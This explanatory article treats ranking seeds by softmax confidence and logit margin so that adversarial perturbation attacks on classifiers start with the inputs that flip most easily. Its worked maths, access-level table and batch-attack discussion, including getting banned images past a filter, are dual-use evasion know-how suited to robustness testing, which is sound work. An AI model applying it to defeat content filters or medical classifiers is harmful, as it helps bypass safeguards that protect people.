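# Using classifier confidence to choose which inputs to attack with adversarial perturbations

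## Why some inputs are easier to flip than others

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that alters a machine-learning classifier's prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" and, after a faint change to the pixels, "turtle". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The attacker changes only the input, not the trained model.

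Inputs differ widely in how much they must change to flip a model's prediction. Attackers, and testers who attack a model to measure its robustness, usually have many candidate inputs and a limited budget, so they gain by starting with the inputs that flip easily, provided they can identify those with little effort. The obvious way to rank inputs is by the model's confidence, since an input on which the model is nearly undecided should need only a small change. This reasoning is exact for one simple kind of model.

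### Logits, probabilities and confidence

A classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Logits can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

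Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, here 0.67. The logit margin is the difference between the two largest logits, here 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The logit margin therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two largest probabilities, and anyone who can see those probabilities can compute it without seeing the logits.

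With two classes, a model needs only one score, z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into the probability of the positive class, and the negative class gets the remainder. The model predicts "positive" when z is above zero and "negative" when it is below. This is equivalent to softmax with logits of z and 0, so the logit margin is |z|. Confidence is σ(|z|), which is 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as |z| grows.

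### The distance to the boundary

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the usual ones. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, limiting this norm caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that change. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change the attack may make under the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files.

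The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes a given input across that boundary. No attack within the perturbation limit ε can succeed on an input whose margin is larger than ε. If the margin is smaller, a successful perturbation exists, but the attacker still has to find it.

The input margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, is the right quantity to sort by, but computing it exactly for a deep neural network is generally intractable (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*). A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, since a closer crossing point may exist, and running attacks is the computation the tester hoped to avoid. Confidence, by contrast, takes only a single pass through the model. Ngnawé and colleagues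 caution that in models with no resistance to attack, every input lies close to the boundary, so the margins may mean little. With a large perturbation limit ε, every input to such a model can be flipped, and a ranking can at best sort them by how hard they are to flip.

### Which attackers can read confidence

With full, or white-box, access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can read its logits directly. A tester examining their own organisation's model normally has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and read what comes back. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, distinguishes between interfaces that return a score for every class, scores for only the top few classes, or just a label. The type of interface determines whether the attacker can sort inputs by confidence at all.

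| Access | What the attacker sees | Confidence | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Weights, logits, gradients | Yes | Yes |
| All probabilities | One probability per class | Yes | Yes, from the two largest |
| Top score only | The predicted class and its probability | Yes | Only if there are two classes |
| Label only | The predicted class | No | No |
| Local substitute model | Everything about the substitute | The substitute's, not the target's | The substitute's, not the target's |

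Real services do not always fit the rows neatly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes three examples, which may have changed since. Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability, which is all an attacker needs when there are only two classes. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top labels, and these did not sum to one. An attacker could still sort inputs by such a score if it rises and falls with the underlying probability, but could not convert it into a distance. Google Photos labeled pictures but gave no scores.

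Researchers disagree about how often attackers can see confidence scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that real applications rarely expose confidence scores or logits. Suya, Suri and colleagues think that most prediction interfaces return confidence values for a few likely classes. They may have different products in mind. A company that sells predictions has reason to supply scores, while a face-matching app shows only "match" or "no match".

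An attacker who sees only labels can estimate how near the boundary an input lies by adding random noise to it many times and counting how often the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues used a version of this as a substitute for the missing probability. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used both noise and a label-only attack that moves along the boundary to guess whether an input had been part of the training data. Both methods take many queries per input, which uses up the queries that sorting was meant to save.

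Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when a classifier hides some or all of its scores. They attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and tried to push each input toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries when all probabilities were visible, 49,624 when only the top label and its probability were visible, and about 2.7 million when only the top label was. Newer methods need far fewer. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques can succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000, although *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still puts label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands.

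A local substitute is a model that the attacker trains or downloads and uses as a stand-in for the target. Attacks that work on the substitute sometimes work on the target too, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that crafting them requires no interaction with the target. Ranking inputs by the substitute's confidence also requires no interaction with the target, but the ranking is useful only to the extent that the two models' decision boundaries are in similar places.

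### One input or a large pool

Sorting inputs by confidence helps only an attacker who can choose among them. Someone who wants a face-recognition gate to accept their own face has a single seed, the unmodified input from which an attack starts, so knowing that other people's faces would be easier doesn't help them. They might still be able to use confidence to estimate how long the attack will take.

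An attacker with a thousand banned images may need to get only twenty of them, any twenty, past a filter. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) calls this a batch attack, in which the attacker has a large pool of starting images, or seeds, each query costs money or risks detection, and every success is worth the same. Seeds can differ widely in how many queries they need. In one ImageNet experiment, the easiest tenth of the seeds that still needed a query-by-query attack took 1,522 queries each on average, against a mean of 14,828 for the full set of 100. An attacker who knew the easiest seeds in advance would need about a tenth as many queries per success. In practice attackers have to estimate which seeds are easiest, and their rankings recover only part of the difference. Sorting seeds by a score based on the target's output cut the queries needed for ten successes from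 25,005 to 1,070 on one CIFAR-10 model but gave little improvement on ImageNet.

A robustness tester may want to show that a model fails, or to report what share of a test set an attacker could flip. A few flipped inputs are enough to show that it fails, and the tester can find them sooner by sorting the inputs by confidence. Reporting the share requires accounting for every input, because a success rate taken from only the easiest ones would overstate the danger.

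### The two-class linear case

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes its score as z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. Applying a sigmoid to z makes this model logistic regression. Its decision boundary is the set of points where z = 0, which is a line when the input has two coordinates and a hyperplane (a flat surface) when it has more.

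To reach the boundary an attacker needs a perturbation δ that brings the score to zero:

w·(x + δ) + b = 0, and therefore w·δ = −z.

Many perturbations satisfy this, and the attacker wants the shortest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is never more than ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, the L2 norm of the weights times the L2 norm of the perturbation. A perturbation that must move the score by |z| therefore has a length of at least |z| / ‖w‖₂. It gets down to that length only by running parallel to w, straight at the boundary, and so

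L2 distance to the boundary = |z| / ‖w‖₂.

The perturbation itself is δ = −z·w / ‖w‖₂², which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe as the orthogonal projection of the input onto the hyperplane. It lands exactly on the boundary, so an attacker has to overshoot slightly. (In their experiments on neural networks they lengthened the final perturbation by 2 per cent.)

The denominator, ‖w‖₂, is the same for every input, so ordering inputs by |z| also orders them by distance. Confidence is σ(|z|), which rises with |z|, so it gives the same order. Choquette-Choo and colleagues write the distance in terms of the probability, applying the inverse sigmoid to recover the score and then dividing by ‖w‖₂. For a confidence c, the inverse sigmoid is ln(c / (1 − c)).

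For w = (3, 4), the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the attacker measures changes by the L-infinity norm, the same argument holds with the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, in place of 5.

| Confidence | Size of z | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

For an input that the model calls positive with confidence 0.95, the shortest L2 perturbation that cancels the score is about (−0.35, −0.47). It changes the score by 3 × (−0.35) + 4 × (−0.47), or about −2.94 before rounding. If the attacker's L2 limit is ε = 0.5, the attacker can flip only inputs with |z| below 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.92. The input at 0.60 is therefore easy to flip, while the one at 0.95 can't be flipped within the limit.

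In the table, L2 distance rises with confidence, but not evenly. It increases by about 0.51 as confidence goes from 0.60 to 0.95, and by another 0.33 from 0.95 to 0.99. Probabilities bunch up near 1, where inputs with almost the same confidence can lie at quite different distances.

The same confidence can correspond to different distances from the boundary in different models. If the weights are doubled from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and the bias b is doubled too, the boundary and every input's distance from it stay the same, but a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.95 becomes 0.997. The inputs keep the same order when ranked by confidence, but a cut-off borrowed from another model may not select inputs at the same distances.

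Ngnawé and colleagues say a model has margin consistency if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. The two-class linear model always has this property, but a neural network may not, because its score is steeper at some inputs than at others.

### The steps of the task

1. Choose a score. With two classes, confidence and |z| give the same order, though |z| is safer when it is available, because probabilities close to 1 round to the same figure and produce ties. Drop any seed that the model already gets wrong. It needs no perturbation, whatever its confidence, and would count as a free success.
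2. Set two cut-offs on the score and split the seeds into low, medium and high confidence groups.
3. Attack in order from the lowest confidence upwards until the budget runs out. For each seed, record the number of queries and the size of the smallest perturbation that worked. A tester should also hold back some budget for a few seeds drawn at random from the high group, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the easy ones with.
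4. Check that the order was right, by comparing the ranking with what the attacks found.

Ngnawé and colleagues use the Kendall rank correlation for this check. It is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no overall relation, and −1 means a complete reversal. Suppose that seeds with confidences of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99 need perturbations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is not, so the correlation is 1/3. Three seeds are too few to judge a ranking by, and even with several hundred, a low value has two possible causes. The confidence scores may be a poor guide to the input margins, or the attack may be too weak to find the shortest perturbations, so that the recorded sizes are in the wrong order. Running a stronger attack on a subset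 of the seeds helps to tell which.

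## Setting the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence

Splitting seeds into low, medium and high confidence groups requires two cut-offs, although sorting them by confidence requires none. In a two-class model, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. A tester can divide that range into three equal parts, set the cut-offs one standard deviation either side of the mean, or put the same number of seeds in each group. Each rule suits a different distribution of scores. Real confidence scores usually cluster near 1, and the three rules then produce very different groups.

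### Three rules for two cut-offs

Dividing the confidence scale from 0.5 to 1 into three equal parts gives cut-offs at 0.667 and 0.833. The groups are similar in size only if the outputs are spread evenly along the scale. They also cover unequal ranges of difficulty. The cut-offs correspond to odds of 2 to 1 and 5 to 1, or logit margins of ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 5 = 1.61. In the earlier linear model, where the weights have an L2 norm of 5, the low group covers distances up to 0.14 from the decision boundary, the medium group covers 0.14 to 0.32, and the high group covers everything beyond 0.32.

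Placing the cut-offs one standard deviation below and above the mean assumes that the outputs roughly follow a normal distribution. If they do, about 68 per cent of inputs fall in the medium group and 16 per cent in each of the others. But confidence can't exceed 1, so the high group is empty whenever the standard deviation is larger than the gap between the mean and 1.

Percentile cut-offs require no assumptions about how the confidence scores are distributed. The tester ranks the seeds by confidence and splits the list into thirds, so the size of each group is known before the attack starts, which helps in planning a budget. But "low" then means only "lower than the rest of this pool". If someone adds fifty seeds with lower confidence, some of the existing seeds move from low to medium, even though their own confidence has not changed.

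Suppose a two-class model gives nine seeds confidences of 0.73, 0.93, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.993, 0.997 and 0.998. Their mean is 0.95 and their standard deviation, treating the nine as the whole pool, is 0.08. An upper cut-off one standard deviation above the mean would be 1.03, which no seed can reach. The same rule works better on the logit margins, which have a mean of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. The lower and upper cut-offs are then 2.5 and 5.5, which correspond to confidences of about 0.924 and 0.996.

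| Rule | Cut-offs, as confidence | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of the scale | 0.667 and 0.833 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation, on confidence | 0.87 and 1.03 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation, on logit margin | 0.924 and 0.996 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Percentiles (thirds) | 0.965 and 0.9915 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the percentile rule fills all three groups evenly, but its low group is misleading. In the linear model, the seeds in that group have confidences of 0.73, 0.93 and 0.96 and lie at L2 distances of 0.20, 0.52 and 0.64 from the boundary. An attacker with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.5 can flip only the first. If a tester reported that one in three "low-confidence" inputs flipped, that result would reflect the choice of cut-off as much as the model.

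The normal rule can fail on logit margins too. A logit margin is never negative, so if the standard deviation exceeds the mean (for example, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5), the lower cut-off falls below zero and the low group is empty. The tester must also apply the rule to the size of the score, |z|, rather than to z, because with two classes z usually has one cluster of values on each side of zero. If half the inputs have scores near +4 and half near −4, the mean of z is about 0 and the standard deviation a little over 4. The medium group then extends from one cluster to the other and includes every input near the boundary.

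A standard deviation is still a convenient unit as long as nobody uses it to infer group sizes. *DNNShield* (2022), which describes a defence for neural networks, measures confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the largest logit exceeds the mean. One adversarial image scored 4.18, and a more strongly perturbed version of it scored 12. A normal distribution would almost never produce a value 12 standard deviations above its mean, so the 68 and 16 per cent shares would be a poor guide to scores like these.

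### What measured confidence scores look like

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023), which develops a defence that switches on only for low-confidence inputs, reports confidence on standard image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, 90 per cent of the correctly classified images had confidence above 0.9, so the equal-parts rule would put at least those images in the high group. If the same images were split into thirds, at least seven in ten of the low group would have confidence above 0.9, because only a tenth of all the images are at or below that value. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on ImageNet, 80 per cent of correctly classified images had confidence above 0.5.

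These models were multi-class, so the calculation illustrates the two-class rules but doesn't test them. Their outputs had also been calibrated, which usually lowers very high confidences. Leaving out misclassified images probably removes many of the least confident ones, but a tester who drops seeds the model already gets wrong does the same.

Without such an adjustment, the crowding can be much worse. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a study of how to stop rivals from copying a classifier through its outputs, reported confidence and logit margins for three models. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

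| Images | Median confidence | Logit margin, 10th percentile | Logit margin, median | Logit margin, 90th percentile | Share with margin below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Above 0.99999 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9996 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half the images would have a confidence of 1.0000 to four decimal places. Extra decimal places would distinguish only some of these images, because in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17.3. With ten classes the threshold is at most 19.5. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had margins of 21 or more, so they would all tie at a confidence of 1, however much their margins differed.

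The logit margins are not normally distributed either. On CIFAR-10 they are skewed towards low values, with the 10th percentile 10.5 below the median and the 90th only 6.6 above it. On CIFAR-100 they are skewed towards high values, with gaps of 4.8 below and 9.5 above. In a normal distribution both gaps would be about 1.28 standard deviations, but the CIFAR-100 gaps imply a standard deviation of about 3.7 for the lower half and 7.4 for the upper half. A tester who applies the normal rule should therefore count the seeds in each group instead of assuming 16, 68 and 16 per cent.

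Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the crowding to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes. They point out that the Tiny-ImageNet model was more confident than the CIFAR-100 model despite having twice as many classes, and that it had started from a strong network already trained on ImageNet. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, but they do show that a tester shouldn't reuse another model's cut-offs just because it has a similar number of classes.

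A medical example is closer to the two-class case. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) reports attacks on a network that labels microscope images as showing a dividing cell (mitosis) or normal tissue. Before 3,749 attacks that tried to turn "mitosis" into "normal", the confidence scores had a mean of 0.96, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a range from 0.90 to 0.99. Splitting the confidence scale into equal parts would put all these images in the high group. The normal rule gives cut-offs of 0.94 and 0.98, both inside the observed range, because the standard deviation is small enough to keep the upper cut-off below 1. Although the confidence range is narrow, the logit margins vary widely, from 2.2 at a confidence of 0.90 to 4.6 at 0.99.

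Some researchers pick a cut-off by looking at a histogram of confidence scores. *Multivariate Time Series Classification of Fermi-Detected Gamma-Ray Transients Using Convolutional-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a four-class astronomy model that gave most of its predictions a confidence of 80 to 90 per cent. The researchers set a single cut-off at 60 per cent because they judged that 70 or 80 per cent would label sound predictions as uncertain, and that 40 or 50 per cent would label ambiguous ones as confident. This method works when the histogram shows two groups with few predictions between them, but it depends on judgement, and someone else might reasonably choose 65 per cent.

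Logits keep differences that softmax compresses. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) plots both for a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, with a standard deviation of 5.0, and it helped separate those digits from misclassified ones and altered images in a way that the softmax values did not. But the largest logit is the wrong score for setting cut-offs when choosing seeds, because adding 10 to every logit raises it by 10 without changing the probabilities or the prediction. The logit margin is safer because it also stays the same.

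When many inputs have the same confidence, the results of a percentile cut-off can depend on which group the ties go to. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the confidence that language models state, as a number from 0 to 100, tracks whether their answers are right. The models mostly gave the same few numbers. When Cacioli split each model's answers at the median, 31 of 33 models passed the test if ties counted as high confidence, but 28 of the 33 failed if ties counted as low. Stated confidence is not a softmax output, but softmax probabilities that round to 1 also create ties. A tester who sees only rounded probabilities should therefore say which group the ties went to.

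### Calibration and rescaled outputs

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 per cent of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Many neural networks are overconfident, meaning their accuracy is lower than their confidence.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before the softmax step. Confidence falls as T rises, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. To choose T, Zimmer and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. They picked the T that minimized the sum of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each group.

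In a two-class model, dividing z by T changes the confidence but not the predictions, the boundary or the order of the inputs, just as rescaling the weights and bias does in the linear example. With more than two classes, the predictions still don't change, but the order of the confidences can. Rescaling can also change which inputs pass a fixed cut-off. With T = 2, an input at 0.924 moves to 0.777 and one at 0.996 moves to 0.940, so both were above a cut-off of 0.9 before rescaling, but only the second is afterwards.

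Halving the logits of the nine seeds changes the equal-parts groups from 0, 1 and 8 seeds to 1, 2 and 6. The normal rule applied to confidence now puts one seed in its high group instead of none. The percentile groups keep the same members. So do the groups that the normal rule makes from logit margins, because the mean, the standard deviation and every margin are also halved. The shift from 0.924 to 0.777 is larger than the slight variation that Zimmer and colleagues expect in a suitable threshold between calibrated and uncalibrated models, though their expectation may hold when T is close to 1.

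A change in confidence alone can be mistaken for a change in robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that text classifiers appeared to resist attacks better after the researchers used temperature scaling to push their confidence to extremes, although their predictions did not change. The researchers concluded that extreme confidence had disrupted the attacks' search and that the models were still vulnerable. A tester who compares two models by the size of their low-confidence groups risks a similar mistake, because an overconfident model can have an empty low group and still have many inputs close to the decision boundary.

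Calibration relates a confidence cut-off to how often the classifier is wrong. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) describes a system for sorting microscope slides with cut-offs chosen by target accuracy. On one laboratory's validation data, its developers had to discard slides with confidence below 0.33, 0.76 and 0.99 for the rest to reach 90, 95 and 98 per cent accuracy respectively. (The system scored each class separately, so its top confidence could fall below 0.5.) The uneven spacing of these cut-offs illustrates why equal divisions of a confidence scale rarely correspond to equal steps in a useful measure such as accuracy.

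A laboratory can use those cut-offs to estimate how many mistakes to expect on ordinary slides, but not how large a perturbation would change a slide's label, because accuracy depends on the true labels and the input margin depends only on where the model's boundary lies. To set cut-offs that reflect difficulty, a tester needs to measure it, for example by counting the queries used in attacks on a sample of seeds.

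### Percentiles in place of fixed probabilities

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) ran into the rescaling problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* when they tried to define a serious attack. They wanted to count only confident misclassifications, in which an attacker changes an input that the model confidently places in one class so that the model confidently places it in the other. The obvious limits were fixed probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 for the positive class.

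The difficulty came from regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model's weights small and so pulls its scores towards zero. With enough regularisation, no permitted change to the input can bring the model's output to 0.95, and the model counts as perfectly robust because it is never confident. Smith and colleagues proposed setting the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's scores on its training data instead, so that they shrink when regularisation shrinks all the scores.

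Their argument for percentiles is sound, but their example of fixed limits contains an arithmetic error. They give the distance between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 as 2.94 on the logit scale, and their diagram places the limits at −1.47 and +1.47. The logit of 0.95 is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so 2.94 is the distance from 0.5 to 0.95. The logit of 0.05 is −2.94, which makes the full distance 5.89. Limits at ±1.47 correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.81. The journal version, *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), repeats the figure of 2.94.

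The slip changes how many pixels an attacker must alter in the example. Smith and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, with each pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so changing a pixel can move the score by at most the size of its weight. The two largest weights, 1.26 and 1.14, add up to less than 2.94, so Smith and colleagues concluded that an attacker must alter at least three pixels. Moving the score by 5.89 takes at least six, because five pixels can move it by at most 1.26 + 4 × 1.14 = 5.82.

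The percentile rule is unaffected, because its limits are percentiles of the scores. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, the 5th and 95th percentiles were −2.03 and +1.94, or probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.87. A fixed probability limit of 0.95 would have been above the 95th percentile of the training data.

These percentiles apply to the signed score, so they mark out a confident group in each class, with everything else in between. A tester who splits |z| into thirds instead gets one high group that mixes the two classes. Smith and colleagues describe their percentiles as a heuristic. A weakness of any percentile rule is that it fixes the share of points counted as confident, so here a tenth of the training points lie beyond the two limits even if the model is barely better than guessing.

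### Drift and class imbalance

A cut-off chosen on one set of data may not suit another. *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network* (2022) argues that developers can fix a threshold in advance for a given model. The researchers found that the confidence threshold that let through only 10 per cent of a model's errors was the same for every sample of the data they used. That is encouraging for data that resemble the test set, but a threshold is harder to carry over to new conditions than to new samples. The developers of the pathology system took a bigger risk when they applied one laboratory's cut-offs unchanged to slides from three others.

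Sampling error can be considerable in a small pilot. If a tester sets the lower percentile cut-off from 100 seeds, the low group could plausibly hold anywhere from 24 to 43 per cent of the full pool instead of a third. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives, also changes the group sizes. Recomputing the percentiles on each new batch restores equal groups but hides the drift. With fixed cut-offs, the tester would see it as growth in the low group, for example from 33 to 50 per cent over several months. A tester who tracks a model over time therefore has a reason to keep the old cut-offs, provided nobody has recalibrated the model since they were set.

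One common kind of drift is a change in how often each class occurs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that when class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same, a classifier's probabilities remain biased towards the frequencies in its training data. With two classes, if the model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives and only 10 per cent of the new inputs are positive, the correction lowers the log odds of the positive class by ln 9, or about 2.2, for every input.

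Unlike temperature scaling, subtracting a constant from the scores can change the order of inputs by confidence. For example, if one input has z = +3 and another has z = −2, the second is closer to the boundary before the correction, with a confidence of 0.88 against 0.95. Afterwards the scores are about +0.8 and −4.2, and the first input is much closer. The corrected order is right if the target's operator has built the correction into the service, because that moves the boundary. If the tester has applied the correction only to a copy of the scores, the boundary is still at z = 0 and the original order is right.

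Class imbalance can also distort the groups. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that models trained on unbalanced data tend to miss many members of the rarer class. If such a model is also less sure of the rare inputs it gets right, those inputs will rank near the bottom. In a pool of 900 common seeds with logit margins around 5 and 100 rare ones with margins around 2, the lowest third would contain nearly all the rare seeds. This doesn't matter to an attacker who values every success equally, but a tester reporting on both classes should set the cut-offs within each class. Otherwise, the low and high groups will differ in class as well as in confidence. The direction of the attack may matter too. In the cancer study, attacks on "mitosis" images changed the score by a median of 0.81 (excluding those that succeeded at once), and attacks on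 "normal" images changed it by 0.27.

### Groups as a coarse ranking

No published study appears to test a three-way split against a full ranking of the same seeds. The closest work, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), treats confidence as continuous. It attacked images with a label-only method and recorded how far each image had to change. It then fitted a smooth curve to perturbation size as a function of confidence, to compare each image with others of similar confidence without cut-offs.

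Without direct evidence, it makes sense to treat the groups as a coarse version of the ranking. Counting the pairs of inputs they put in order shows how coarse they are. The nine seeds form 36 pairs, and a full ranking orders all of them. Thirds order 27 and leave the 9 pairs within groups tied. The normal rule on logit margins orders 20, while equal parts and the normal rule on confidence order only 8 each. In a large pool, thirds order two-thirds of all pairs, and groups of 16, 68 and 16 per cent order a little under half. If 90 per cent of the inputs share one group, less than a fifth of the pairs are ordered.

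The scores that define the groups also rank the seeds within them. An attacker who works through a group in random order ignores this ranking without gaining anything. The loss is small only if small differences in confidence are poor predictors of difficulty, which depends on the model.

Groups are more useful for sampling and reporting. A tester who reserves some of the budget for high-confidence seeds has to define which seeds those are, and success rates for three groups are easier to read than a list of a thousand results. Splitting the seeds into thirds by logit margin is a reasonable default for both purposes, as long as the report gives the cut-offs as logit margins and the number of seeds in each group. Cacioli's advice for language models, to state the cut-off with every result and show the results at several cut-offs, also applies here. If a difference between groups disappears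 when the cut-off moves from 0.95 to 0.97, it is weak evidence about the model.

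## Scoring confidence when there are many classes

In a two-class model, each probability determines the other, so every sensible confidence score ranks the inputs in the same order. With more classes, two inputs can have the same top probability but very different second-highest probabilities. The order of attack then depends on which score the tester picks.

### Four scores for K classes

Write K for the number of classes, p1 and p2 for the two largest probabilities, and z1 and z2 for the two largest logits.

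| Score | Formula | Least confident | Most confident | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p1 | 1/K | 1 | Largest probability |
| Probability gap | p1 − p2 | 0 | 1 | Two largest probabilities |
| Logit margin | z1 − z2 = ln(p1/p2) | 0 | No upper limit | Two largest probabilities |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, over all classes | ln K | 0 | Every probability |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. Unlike the other scores, a higher entropy means lower confidence, so a tester who uses it attacks the inputs with the highest entropy first.

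In a two-class model, a top probability of 0.5 marks the decision boundary. With more classes, no single value marks it. The two leading classes tie at the boundary, and the probability of each can be anything from 1/K, when all K classes tie, to 0.5, when the other classes have zero probability. Values near 1/K are uncommon. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) points out that a top probability of 1/3 with three classes requires three equal logits, while 1/2 with two classes requires only two. If a tester divides the scale for 1,000 classes, from 0.001 to 1, into three equal parts, the low group ends at 0.334. An input exactly on a boundary can have a top probability of 0.45, which would put it in the medium group.

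### Two inputs in opposite orders

Suppose a model has 11 classes. For input A, it gives a probability of 0.50 to one class, 0.48 to another, and splits the remaining 0.02 evenly among the other nine. For input B, it gives 0.40 to one class and 0.06 to each of the other ten.

| Score | A | B | Easier input by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | B |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 2.05 | B |
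| Probability gap | 0.02 | 0.34 | A |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 1.90 | A |

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the leader. The runner-up in A has to gain about 4 per cent relative to the leader, while some class in B has to gain nearly sevenfold. B has ten rivals, and one of them may gain quickly as the input changes. But if the logits change linearly, B is nearer to a boundary than A only if its gap to one of those rivals closes more than about 46 times as fast as A's gap to its runner-up.

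Top probability ranks B as easier because it counts every class. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives

p1 = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(z1 − zj))), where the sum runs over all the other classes j.

Each of B's ten rival classes adds 0.15 to the sum, which lowers the top probability to 0.40. If B had only one rival at the same distance and the other classes had no probability, the top probability would be 0.87, but the logit margin would still be 1.90. The top probability and the logit margin rank inputs in nearly the same order when the two leading classes hold almost all the probability. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), a study of when a classifier should decline to answer, assumes this condition in its proof that the logit margin is an optimal score for that task.

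*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives a small example in which the distances to the boundaries are known exactly. Four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, and a linear classifier assigns each point to its quadrant, so the boundaries are the two axes. When the least confident fifth of the points was set aside, top probability selected points near the origin, where all four classes meet, while the margin selected points near any boundary. With the paper's logits, the point (0.3, 0.3) has a top probability of 0.37 and lies 0.3 from the nearest axis, while the point (0.1, 2) has a top probability of 0.51 and lies only 0.1 away. Top probability therefore gives the point closer to a boundary the higher confidence. The logit margins, 0.42 and 0.14, rank the two points correctly. In this classifier the distance is always the logit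 margin divided by √2, but in real networks the ratio between them isn't constant.

### Computing the logit margin from returned probabilities

With many classes, the logit margin is still ln(p1/p2), so an attacker can compute it from the probabilities without access to the logits. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the logarithms of all the probabilities give every logit up to a shared constant, which is enough to compare any two classes. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which uses the margin to judge rankings of possible rare diseases, cautions that such algebra doesn't make the margin a useful signal, so its usefulness has to be measured.

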